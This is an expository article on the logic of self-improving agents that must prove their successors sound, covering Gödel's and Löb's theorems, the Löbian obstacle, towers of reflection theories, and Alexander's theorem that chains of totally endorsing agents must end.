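# Can agents that fully verify their successors build unbounded chains of more capable agents?

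## The question and the logic it needs

A self-improving agent is a program that can rewrite its own code or build another program to replace it. The rewritten or new program is called its successor. Suppose such an agent runs a water treatment plant and may hand the plant over to a successor only after verifying that whatever the successor concludes is true. Each successor must follow the same rule. Logicians and AI researchers have studied how long a chain of verified successors can be, and whether its members can keep becoming more capable.

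Interest in such chains goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine far better than every human at all intellectual activities could design machines better than itself, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The hypothesised process in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one, at a growing pace, is now called an intelligence explosion.

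Good's argument does not require the designer to verify anything, but safety is a reason to add that requirement. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if a system reaches superintelligence by modifying itself, the outcome depends on how correctly the original agent reasoned about its modifications. The agent cannot work out in advance what its successor would do in every situation, because then the successor would be no smarter than the agent. It has to reason abstractly instead. For instance, without knowing which valves the successor will open, it could prove that the successor will open a valve only after finding a proof that opening it is safe.

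Most of the work on such chains takes "verify" to mean "prove". In the abstract of a later paper, published in MIRI's *New report*, Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They use proof because they consider it the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

Small systems of this kind exist. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose rules can be changed by the programs it runs. A gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof, accepted by the proof checker Lean, that the new interpreter extends the old one without disturbing what already worked. One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplication operator, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate rejected a change that would have doubled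 every numeric result. Programs can also change the gate's standard, through another gate one level up. But each proof concerns one property of one change, whereas the agent at the water plant has to establish something about everything its successor will ever conclude.

### Length, strength and capability

People often confuse three questions about these chains. Can a chain go on forever? Can each successor be at least as strong in logic as its parent, meaning that it can prove at least as much? Can each successor be more capable, in the ordinary sense of solving more problems or solving them faster?

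The length of a chain, the logical strength of its agents and their capability need not increase together. Setting verification aside, an agent that copies itself without end founds an infinite chain in which neither strength nor capability increases. If each copy runs on faster hardware, capability rises but logical strength does not. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, notes that a successor may know less mathematics than its parent and still outperform it in real time, perhaps running so fast that the parent could not feasibly simulate it. So a proof that certain chains must end does not show that they end before reaching some impressive level of capability.

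### Theories and proofs

We need some logic to say exactly what an agent verifies. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a program must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences that a machine can check line by line. The theorems are the sentences that have proofs, and they are what an agent reasoning with the theory can conclude.

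The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a handful of axioms for adding one, addition and multiplication. Two of them are that x + 0 = x, and that x plus the number after y is the number after x + y. It follows that 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0, which is the number after 1, which is 2. PA also has infinitely many axioms of induction, one for each property its language can express. The axiom for a property is that if 0 has it, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction can prove general laws, such as 0 + x = x for every x, that calculating particular sums cannot establish.

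PA's formulas are about numbers, but they can express facts about proofs because proofs can be coded as numbers. If the symbol "0" has the code 1 and the symbol "=" has the code 2, the formula 0 = 0 has the codes 1, 2, 1, which can be combined into the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 gives back the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded in the same way, and calculation can then settle whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a formula of arithmetic can express this relation.

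Logicians write □A for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A", where the proof is in a chosen theory, here PA (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). Whenever PA proves A, it also proves □A. For example, PA proves 1 + 1 = 2, so it also proves □(1 + 1 = 2), by exhibiting the number that codes the proof and checking it. But PA proves "if □A, then A" only when it already proves A. This result, Löb's theorem, causes much of the difficulty with chains of agents.

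### Consistency, soundness and Gödel's second theorem

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", expresses the consistency of PA. Every sound theory is consistent, because contradictions are not true, but a consistent theory need not be sound. *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) notes that one can construct infinitely many consistent theories in the language of basic arithmetic, and that many of them are false.

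Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The argument uses a sentence G for which PA proves "G if and only if not □G". If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, as it does for all its theorems, and it would prove "not □G" because of the way G is built. That is a contradiction, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

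The gap is a narrow one. If PA is consistent, then for each particular number PA can prove that this number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. What it cannot prove is the general statement that no number does. Nor does the theorem make the consistency of PA doubtful or unknowable, since it concerns only what PA itself proves. Add the sentence "PA is consistent" to PA as a new axiom, and the enlarged theory proves it in one line. (The enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency, of course.)

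This already limits the first agent in a chain. Soares and Fallenstein describe the inference we would like it to make: the successor reasons much as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound. An agent whose theory is PA cannot prove the second premise, because it cannot even prove that PA is consistent.

Gödel's theorem also gives an example of a consistent theory that proves something false. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, points out that adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent if PA is. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Since PA is consistent, the new theory is too, and its added axiom is false.

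The new theory also proves itself inconsistent, because it contains all of PA's axioms and any contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in it too. Raatikainen (2006) offered the same example in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, and wrote that by Gödel's second theorem PA proves neither its consistency nor its inconsistency. Koskensilta (2006) replied that the claim about inconsistency needs a further assumption, because a consistent theory might wrongly prove itself inconsistent, as the new theory does.

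An agent that relied on the theory above could make harmful mistakes. Suppose a pump at the water plant will shut off once a certain program finds a contradiction in PA. A successor that reasons with the theory concludes that the program will find one and the pump will stop. If PA is consistent, the pump runs forever, and the successor's reasoning never produces a contradiction that would expose the mistake.

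### Four things that "verify" can mean

In the weakest sense, to verify a successor is to establish that its theory is consistent. Consistency guarantees more than the pump example suggests. Suppose a successor proves that the plant's control program, started in a given state, never opens the overflow valve. This is a universal claim: for every n, the valve is still shut after n steps. If the program in fact opens the valve at step 5,000, and the successor's theory contains basic arithmetic, the theory can also prove that the valve opened by following the calculation through those steps, so it is inconsistent. A consistent theory of this sort therefore never proves a false purely universal claim. Raatikainen (2011), in *Inconsistency of P*, states the general result: a theory that proves every true claim of the form "some calculation comes out this way" is consistent exactly when all its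 universal theorems are true.

A verifier can make the stronger demand that all the successor's theorems of one restricted kind be true. That kind can't be limited to universal claims, because requiring those to be true adds nothing to requiring consistency. The usual choice is existential claims, which have the form "some number passes this check". Examples are "the control program will at some point close the valve" and "PA is inconsistent". A verifier that makes this demand would reject the theory that was wrong about the pump. Logicians call a theory that meets it 1-consistent.

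Even then, more complicated theorems can be false. Suppose PA is sound, and add the axiom "PA proves some false existential claim". The axiom is false, yet one can show from Gödel's second theorem that every existential theorem of the enlarged theory is true. To rule out such errors, the verifier has to establish full soundness, which means that all the successor's theorems are true. Arithmetic cannot express this in one sentence, because no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. One can only write a separate sentence "if □A, then A" for each sentence A, where □A now means that the successor's theory proves A. A reflection principle is a statement that whatever a given theory proves is true, sometimes only for sentences of one kind.

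The strongest sense adds knowledge of how the successor works. Alexander considers a parent that knows its successor is truthful and also knows the successor's code, from which it can derive a program that lists everything the successor knows. An agent that proves a theory sound by studying its axioms already has such a program. But an agent could also learn from a reliable source that a sealed machine never errs, and still have no idea what the machine will conclude. Alexander's earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), uses the term total endorsement for knowing both that a successor is truthful and what its code is, and argues that designing a system strongly suggests knowing its code. That is plausible for a program written line by line, but less obvious for a system that several designers build together, each keeping part of the code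 secret. Alexander's 2020 paper treats that case as a loophole.

### Ordinals, and descents that must end

Some of the theorems about chains assign each agent an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting past the finite numbers. The ordinals begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on. After all of these comes ω (omega), the first infinite ordinal, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω·2. Ordinals describe positions in a line. For example, we can list all the even numbers before the odd numbers: 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …. Here 0 is at position 0, 2 is at position 1, and the number 1 is at position ω because infinitely many numbers come before it. The number 3 is at position ω+1, and the whole line has length ω·2.

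A climb through the ordinals can go on forever, as counting does, but a descent must end. Everything below ω is a natural number, so the first step down from ω lands on some natural number n, and at most n more steps can follow. Every descent from ω is therefore finite, but no fixed number limits the length of all such descents, because n can be arbitrarily large.

A descent from ω·2 can involve this free choice twice. The first step can land on ω+n for any n, and after at most n more steps the descent has reached ω or dropped below it. From ω, the next step can again go to any ordinary number. One such descent is ω·2, ω+2, ω+1, ω, 3, 2, 1, 0. Every descent ends, however high it starts, because any nonempty collection of ordinals has a least member, and the members of an endless descent would have none. Logicians call the ordinals well-founded for this reason. The positive fractions are not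 well-founded, since 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on descend without end.

Ordinals also measure logical strength. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using induction along the ordinals up to ε₀ (epsilon-zero), which is far larger than ω·2. By Gödel's second theorem, PA itself cannot prove this form of induction. Roughly, the further up the ordinals a theory can justify induction, the more it can prove. Alexander ranks agents in a related way, by the program-encoded ordinals they can recognise.

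If full verification forces each successor to have a smaller ordinal than its parent, the chain must stop, whatever ordinal it began with, but it can be long. For example, an agent with the ordinal ω could build a successor with the ordinal 1,000,000. If each later successor's ordinal is one less than its parent's, the chain can contain more than a million agents.

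## Why agents that demand proof must build weaker successors

Even the simplest model of an agent that verifies its successor produces this kind of descent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe the model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft released in June 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) explains that "tiling" agents have decision systems that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most direct way of designing such an agent fails.

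### A parent and its successor

The model has two agents, a parent and the successor it may build, with a shared goal G. At the water plant, G might be that all the water leaving the plant today is fit to drink. *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care*, a restatement written a decade later, makes explicit that the agents' environment is closed, deterministic and fully known. A correct proof that an action will work therefore guarantees that it will.

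Each of the two agents performs an action only after proving in its own theory that the action achieves G or leaves things undisturbed. The second alternative allows an agent to do something harmless, or nothing at all, when it can't find a way to achieve G. The rule also applies to building the successor, since that is one of the parent's actions.

In the model, an agent can't satisfy the rule by predicting each of its successor's actions and proving each one safe, because a successor that predictable would be no smarter than its parent. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers wanted a machine that played better than they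 did, so they had to give up knowing its moves in advance.

A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. In principle they could, but they would be carrying out Deep Blue's search themselves, far more slowly, and wouldn't need the machine.

The programmers still had good reason to expect strong play. According to *Vingean reflection*, they reasoned about how Deep Blue searched through possible continuations, and reached a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively. In the model, the parent must hold a belief of this sort, in the form of a proof. The proof may mention the successor's actions only in general statements that begin "for every action b", and may not name the action the successor will take.

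General statements of this kind are harder to prove for some systems than for others. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Existing program verification techniques could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general's behaviour would be an entirely different problem, because it would have far more autonomy and would use strategies that nobody had thought of beforehand.

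### What the parent has to prove

Let Safe(b) be the sentence "action b, if performed, achieves G or leaves things undisturbed". Suppose for simplicity that the successor acts at most once. The parent can then try to justify building it as follows.

1. For every action b, if the successor performs b, then the successor's theory proves Safe(b).
2. For every action b, if the successor's theory proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.
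3. Therefore, for every action b that the successor performs, Safe(b) is true.
4. If the successor performs no action, it leaves things undisturbed.
5. Therefore, building the successor achieves G or leaves things undisturbed.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. For example, the code might contain only one instruction that sends power to the valves, which runs only if a proof checker has accepted a proof of Safe(b) for the action in question. The parent doesn't have to know which proofs the successor will find. The fourth line also comes from the code, and the third and fifth follow by elementary logic from the lines before them.

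Unlike the first line, the second is a reflection principle, limited to claims about safety, and studying the proof checker cannot establish it. The checker guarantees only that a list of sentences follows the rules of the successor's theory. If that theory can prove falsehoods, the valve may be unsafe to open even when the successor has a valid proof that it is safe.

A parent that already acts on whatever its theory proves can still have trouble approving a successor that uses the same theory. It accepts its own proofs one at a time, as it finds them, but to approve the successor it has to prove in advance that no proof of safety in the theory could ever be wrong.

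### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory can prove little about the truth of its own theorems. Let T be any theory that contains PA, and let □A mean that T proves A. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if □A, then A", then T proves A.

The proof uses three facts about provability. First, whenever T proves a sentence A, it also proves □A. Second, T proves that proofs can be combined: if □(A → B) and □A, then □B, where → means "if … then". The combined proof is the two proofs written one after the other, with B added as the last line. Third, T proves that if □A, then □□A, which is the first fact stated and proved within T.

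It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's method for building a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability also yields a sentence L for which T proves "L if and only if (□L → A)". In effect, L is the sentence "if T proves this sentence, then A".

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following.

1. L → (□L → A). This is half of the equivalence that defines L.
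2. □(L → (□L → A)). T has just proved the sentence in step 1, so by the first fact it proves that the sentence is provable.
3. □L → □(□L → A). If L has a proof, combining it with the proof of step 1 gives a proof of □L → A.
4. □L → (□□L → □A). The same fact about combining proofs applies again, this time to □L → A.
5. □L → □□L. This is the third fact.
6. □L → □A. Step 5 supplies the □□L that step 4 asks for.
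7. □L → A. By the supposition, □A leads to A.
8. L. Step 7 is exactly the condition to which L is equivalent.
9. □L. T has now proved L, so it proves that L is provable.
10. A. This follows from steps 7 and 9.

The first six steps hold for any sentence A. The proof uses the supposition only at step 7, to get from "A is provable" to "A", and T then needs three more steps to prove A. So if A is "0 = 1", and T proves "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", then T proves 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the implication amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's.

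### The line that fails

Suppose the parent and the successor both use T. The parent has to prove "if □Safe(b), then Safe(b)" for every action b to establish the second line of its argument. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given action only if T proves that the action is safe. The parent could therefore approve the successor only if it could prove beforehand that every action available to the successor is safe. The successor's search for proofs would then make no difference, because even actions chosen at random would be safe.

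Some actions at a real plant are unsafe, such as emptying the chlorine tank into the drinking water, and the parent can prove that this one is. If it could also prove that T's proofs of safety are always right, it could conclude that T contains no proof that emptying the tank is safe. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, the parent would then have proved in T that T is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

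Giving the successor a stronger theory doesn't help. A theory that contains all of T's axioms proves everything T proves, so a parent that proved the successor's theorems true would also have proved T's theorems true. In the direct formulation, an agent that acts only on proofs therefore can't approve a successor that uses the agent's own theory or a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this result the Löbian obstacle.

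The obstacle also affects agents that meet without one having built the other. In Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013), an AI that reasons with PA finds an automated theorem prover and establishes that it uses PA too. The prover's screen shows a lemma that the AI could use. The AI can prove that a proof of the lemma exists, but it can't infer the lemma from that. It therefore treats a proof it has checked itself differently from one that another machine has checked in the same way.

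Fallenstein defends this restriction, which can look like an irrational prejudice, with a story set in a world with an infinite past. A young mathematician is certain of a theorem because her thesis advisor, who uses the same system of reasoning and states only what she has proved, told her so. The advisor learned it from her own advisor in the same way, and so on without a beginning. Each of them has checked that the one before is reliable, yet nobody has ever proved the theorem. If a theory could accept its own theorems on trust, a chain like this could "prove" anything, including 0 = 1. Fallenstein concludes that something must decrease from each link of a chain of trust to the next, so that the chain eventually reaches someone who actually proved the theorem. In the direct formulation, the strength of the theory decreases.

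### The tower of theories

A parent whose theory is T can't prove T sound, but a stronger theory can. One such theory, T+1, is T plus the axiom "if T proves A, then A" for every sentence A. Where A contains a variable, as Safe(b) does, the axiom covers every value of the variable at once. If T is sound, these axioms are true, so T+1 is sound too. But the new axioms cover only what T proves. Covering everything T+1 proves requires a theory T+2, which adds "if T+1 proves A, then A" for every A, and then T+3, and so on.

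T+ω comes after all the finite levels and contains the axioms of every T+n. It includes the soundness of each finite level but not its own, which first appears in T+ω+1. In general, T+α consists of T together with the soundness of T+β for every ordinal β below α, and T+0 is T.

An agent with T+α can build an agent with T+β exactly when β is less than α. If β is less than α, the step that blocked the parent before, "if the successor's theory proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", is one of the parent's axioms, and the rest of the argument goes through. If β is at least α, T+β contains all of T+α, and the parent can prove this, so a proof that T+β's theorems are true would also prove that T+α's theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, the parent could then prove every sentence, which is impossible if its theory is consistent.

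So each successor uses a theory lower in the tower than its parent's. An agent with T+5 can start a chain of five successors, which use T+4, T+3, T+2, T+1 and T. The last of these can't build another agent that uses T. It could continue the chain only with agents that use fragments of T, such as PA with induction restricted to simpler properties.

An agent that starts at T+ω still has a finite chain of successors, because every level below ω is finite. If it chooses T+1,000 for its first successor, the next can have T+999, and so on down to T, which makes 1,001 successors. An agent with T+ω+1 can give its first successor T+ω and let that successor choose the finite level, which delays the choice by one generation. Higher starting points delay it for longer, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every chain in the tower ends. Infinite sequences of theories outside the tower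 can behave differently.

Any change an agent makes to its own code, however small, also counts as building a successor. If the agent at the water plant starts with T+ω, chooses T+1,000 for its first successor and revises its code once a day, it runs out of levels in less than three years. After that, it could not correct even a typo in its code and still reason with T.

### What weaker theories lose

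Each successor down the tower can also prove less mathematics than its parent. At the least, it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, though its parent could prove this. A more concrete example comes from sequences that the logician Reuben Goodstein studied in the 1940s.

A Goodstein sequence starts with any whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2 with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3, subtracts 1, and writes the result in powers of 3. The next step replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and the base keeps rising by one at each step. For example, 3 is 2 + 1, so the first step gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The second step replaces that 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, which gives 3 again. In base 4, the number 3 has no 4s to replace, so each later step only subtracts 1. The full sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

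The Goodstein sequence that starts from 4 grows at first. Since 4 is 2², changing the base from 2 to 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26, and the next numbers are 41, 60, 83 and 109. Goodstein proved that this and every other such sequence eventually reaches 0. He replaced the base in each expression with ω, so 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, becomes the ordinal ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Raising the base doesn't change these ordinals, and subtracting 1 makes them smaller. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so they must reach 0, and the numbers must too.

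PA can prove this for any particular starting number. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA can't prove it for all starting numbers at once, because the general argument needs descents from ordinals as close as you like to ε₀, the ordinal in Gentzen's consistency proof. PA+1 can prove the general statement. The individual proofs all follow the same recipe, so PA can prove that for every number n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0. PA+1 adds the assumption that whatever PA proves is true, so every sequence reaches 0.

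Suppose a controller at the plant takes a number from the operator, computes that number's Goodstein sequence and closes a valve when the sequence reaches 0. An agent with PA+1 can prove that the valve will close for every number the operator could enter. If it builds a successor with PA, the successor can prove this for any specific number, but it can't prove that the valve will close for every number.

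This probably wouldn't affect a real plant at all. The sequence that starts from 4 takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0, so the controller wouldn't close the valve within the lifetime of the universe, whatever anyone can prove about it. The loss of strength is certain, but examples like this one don't show that it would make the successor worse at its job. The limit on the number of successors is a more serious problem.

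Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not expect the difficulty to block AI. In its summary of their paper, MIRI attributes the difficulty to building the formalism "in the most straightforward way" and reports technical methods that avoid it, some of which keep each successor at full strength. MIRI also acknowledges that these methods only partly resolve the underlying puzzles, and that nobody has found a basic decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities. People routinely make plans that depend on their own future reasoning without proving it sound, so doing this is clearly possible. The obstacle shows that one natural formal account of how to do it is wrong.

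Some researchers still regard the Löbian obstacle as a practical concern. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* discusses AI systems that simulate agents, which may run simulations of their own. It expresses doubt that anyone can formally guarantee the safety of every layer without overcoming the obstacle. As fallbacks, it proposes looking for informal guarantees that still give high certainty, or limiting the number of layers.

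### Trust from outside the theory

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers argues that the model makes an unreasonable demand. An agent can't prove its own theory sound but acts on its own proofs anyway, so it must already believe, on grounds outside the theory, that its proofs are a reliable guide to the world. That belief extends to proofs the agent didn't find itself. If it covers every proof in T, the agent can delegate proving to a successor with more computing power and rely on the results.

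Rogers places the belief outside the theory because truth depends on what the theory's symbols refer to, which the theory can't determine. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can follow its rules of inference perfectly and still draw false conclusions about a real game. An agent has to learn from experience whether its way of reasoning suits its environment, and should revise that reasoning when it fails. On this view, Löb's theorem is a roundabout way of reaching David Hume's conclusion that logic alone can't justify our expectations about the world.

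Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, answered in the comments on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* by asking what the agent does with this extra belief. If its designers write "T is sound" into its reasoning, the agent effectively has T+1. It can approve successors that use T, but not successors that share its extra belief, so it can't approve a copy of itself. If the designers instead leave its reasoning and its rule for acting unchanged, the belief sits unused in the agent's "back pocket", as Demski put it, and the parent's argument fails at the same line as before.

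Rogers replied that the successor's opinion of T doesn't matter, because the parent only needs the proofs in T that the successor produces. The successor could even use an inconsistent theory privately, as long as it produced only valid proofs in T. Demski thought that the problem remained in one of two forms. If the parent may use more than T in deciding how to act and the successor may not, the parent has made its successor weaker, which everyone wanted to avoid. If both may use only T, the parent can't prove that delegating is safe. Demski added that the obstacle concerns proofs the successor has yet to find, since an agent can check a finished proof line by line and accept it.

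Requiring finished proofs could partly solve this problem. A later commenter suggested placing the successor inside a verifier and repeating the arrangement for each new delegation. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a slow parent could make good use of a much smarter successor. But the parent would have to approve every action, so it could never hand over control.

Like Demski, Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and the 2013 proofs. But Rogers rejected the definition of trust, arguing that if an agent can't trust even itself under some definition, something is wrong with the definition. Demski later conceded part of this, writing that it had been unproductive to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, when the original paper's claim was only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one.

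The dispute is about whether the decision to build a successor must itself rest on a proof. A designer who is confident that T is sound could drop that requirement and add a clause to the agent's rule: "you may also build any agent that uses T and follows this same rule, including this clause". Such agents could keep building successors forever without any loss of strength. If T is sound, all their other actions will be safe, because they must prove in T that each one is safe before taking it.

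Rogers is right that trust from outside the theory can keep a chain going. But the agents in this chain rely on the designer's judgement and haven't established that their successors' conclusions are true. The clause also covers only the kind of successor the designer had in mind. If an agent came up with a better rule for deciding when to act, the clause would not permit a successor that followed it. The agent would have to prove the new design safe, and if that design also relied on proofs in T, the agent would run into Löb's theorem again.

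## The theorem that chains of total endorsement must end

The mathematician Samuel Alexander proved that a chain of agents must end if every agent in it knows the next agent's code, knows that everything the next agent knows is true, and knows one basic fact about ordinals. In the tower T, T+1, T+2 and so on, agents approve a successor only after proving that it is safe. Alexander's theorem holds whatever theories the agents use, so it also covers agents whose theories don't form a tower, and it covers agents that learn some of their mathematics without proving it, for instance from a reliable teacher.

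In the 2011 seminar talk *Well-foundedness of machine knowers*, Alexander asked whether an infinite sequence of truthful machines could exist in which each machine knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. The answer was no, provided the machines understand ordinals. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* contains the full proof. Alexander's 2020 paper on the Knight-Darwin Law gives a less technical version and answers several objections.

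### Programs that stand for ordinals

An agent needs a way to write down an ordinal before it can know anything about that ordinal. Alexander uses computer programs as notations. A program is an ordinal notation if everything it prints is an ordinal notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs stand for.

This rule is not circular, because it starts from a program that prints nothing. The program End stops immediately, so it has no outputs that could break the rule. It is therefore a notation, and it stands for 0. The program Print('End') prints End and stops, so it stands for 1, the smallest ordinal above 0. Print('Print('End')') prints the program for 1, so it stands for 2.

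We could go on like this forever without reaching ω, but a short loop gets there:

1. Let X be the text "End".
2. Print X.
3. Wrap X in another Print instruction, and return to step 2.

Suppose a program P prints End, then Print('End'), then Print('Print('End')'), and so on forever. Its outputs stand for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so P stands for the smallest ordinal above all of them, ω. A program that prints P and stops stands for ω+1. If the loop starts with the text of P instead of "End", its outputs stand for ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and the program stands for ω·2. Nested loops reach ω·ω, and with more ingenuity a programmer can reach ε₀ and far beyond.

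Some programs that print only programs are not notations. One example is a program that prints its own text and stops. It would be a notation if its only output were one, but that output is the program itself, so nothing establishes that it qualifies. Alexander's definition excludes it by taking the smallest collection of programs that satisfies the rule. An equivalent test is to run a program, run one of its outputs, run one of that program's outputs, and so on. If the original program is a notation, every such sequence ends at a program that prints nothing, because each step goes to a smaller ordinal. The program that prints itself fails this test because its sequence never ends.

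No program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would print only notations, so it would itself be a notation and would have to print itself. The ordinal it stands for would then be larger than itself.

### What an agent knows, and its rank

Proving anything about what agents know requires a definition of knowledge that applies to very different machines. In *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Alexander proposes that an agent knows a mathematical sentence if it would eventually list that sentence when told to list all the sentences it knows. The agent relies on its own understanding of the word "know", so the definition isn't circular. The agent has unlimited time and memory, and it receives no new information after it starts.

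The agent lists the sentences it knows instead of answering yes or no about each one. Suppose an agent always gave such answers, never claimed to know something false, and knew PA's axioms and everything that followed from what it knew. Whenever a program halts, PA proves that it does, so we could use the agent's answers to determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. A list avoids the problem because a sentence that has not appeared yet may still appear later.

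It also doesn't matter how the agent acquired its knowledge. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent lists a certain program as a notation for ε₀ because it trusts its mathematics professor, who said that ε₀ is an ordinal.

A mechanical knowing agent is an agent whose knowledge some program can list. Alexander assumes that these idealised agents know every truth of pure logic, that they know B whenever they know both A and "if A, then B", and that everything they know is true. The sentences in question are about which programs print what, which programs are notations, and what the various agents know. The language doesn't even need symbols for addition and multiplication.

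An agent's ordinal rank is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal denoted by a program that the agent knows to be a notation. Suppose the only programs an agent knows to be notations are End, Print('End'), Print('Print('End')') and so on. Its rank is ω. The agent may be able to print the text of P, but that doesn't raise its rank, because it doesn't know that P is a notation. Alexander calls the rank a measure of intelligence, but the proof doesn't depend on that description.

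Every agent's rank has a notation that the agent doesn't recognise as one. Some program lists everything the agent knows, so another program can print just the programs that the agent knows to be notations. These are all notations, because the agent's knowledge is true. So the program that prints them is a notation too, and it stands for the agent's rank. If the agent knew that this program was a notation, its rank would be larger than itself. The theorem depends on the fact that a different agent can know this without contradiction.

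### The proof

One agent totally endorses another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. The endorsing agent is the parent, and the agent it endorses is the child.

To know the child's truthfulness, the parent must know "if the child knows A, then A" for every sentence A. To know the child's code, it must be able to name programs that list the child's knowledge. More exactly, for every property φ there must be a program n such that the parent knows

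∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ n prints x),

where K means "the child knows that" and ∀x means "for every x". If φ is the property of being a notation, for example, the parent must know a program that prints exactly those programs that the child knows to be notations. A parent that has the child's source code can produce all the programs it needs.

Alexander's theorem is that if the parent totally endorses the child, and knows the rule that a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, then the parent has a higher rank than the child. To prove it, let N be the program that the parent knows prints exactly the child's known notations. The parent can reason as follows.

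1. N prints a program exactly when the child knows that program to be a notation. The parent knows this because it knows the child's code.
2. If the child knows a program to be a notation, then it is a notation. The parent knows this because it knows that the child is truthful.
3. Therefore, everything N prints is a notation.
4. If everything N prints is a notation, then N is a notation. This is the rule about notations.
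5. Therefore, N is a notation.

Everything the parent knows is true, so N prints exactly the notations that the child knows. N therefore stands for the smallest ordinal above all the ordinals those notations stand for, which is the child's rank. The parent knows that N is a notation, so the parent's rank is above the ordinal that N stands for, and hence above the child's.

For example, suppose someone has told a child that P is a notation, as are End, Print('End') and so on. The child can't work out what any other program prints, so it knows no other notations. Its rank is the smallest ordinal above 0, 1, 2, … and ω, which is ω+1. A parent that totally endorses this child can define a program N that prints P and then everything P prints. N stands for ω+1, and the parent knows that N is a notation, so the parent's rank is at least ω+2.

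The gap is wider when both parent and child understand what the Print instruction does. The child would then know that a program that prints only P is a notation, that a program that prints only that program is also a notation, and so on. This would give it notations for ω+1, ω+2 and every later ordinal below ω·2. If it knew no others, its rank and the ordinal N stands for would both be ω·2. The parent could then wrap N in Print instructions as many times as it liked, so its rank would be at least ω·3.

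### Why the chain ends, and what this assumes

Suppose there were an infinite chain of agents, each totally endorsing the next. By the theorem, each agent would have a smaller rank than the one before it. But ordinals cannot decrease forever, so no such chain exists.

Someone who thinks that recognising large ordinals has nothing to do with intelligence still has to accept this corollary, because its statement involves neither intelligence nor rank. Ranks appear only in the proof. The corollary also rules out two agents that totally endorse each other, since alternating between them would make an infinite chain.

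The corollary assumes that:

- every agent's knowledge includes the truths of logic and everything that follows from what the agent knows;
- for every agent, some program can list this knowledge;
- everything each agent knows is true;
- every agent knows that a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation;
- every agent knows the code of the next agent;
- every agent knows that the next agent is truthful.

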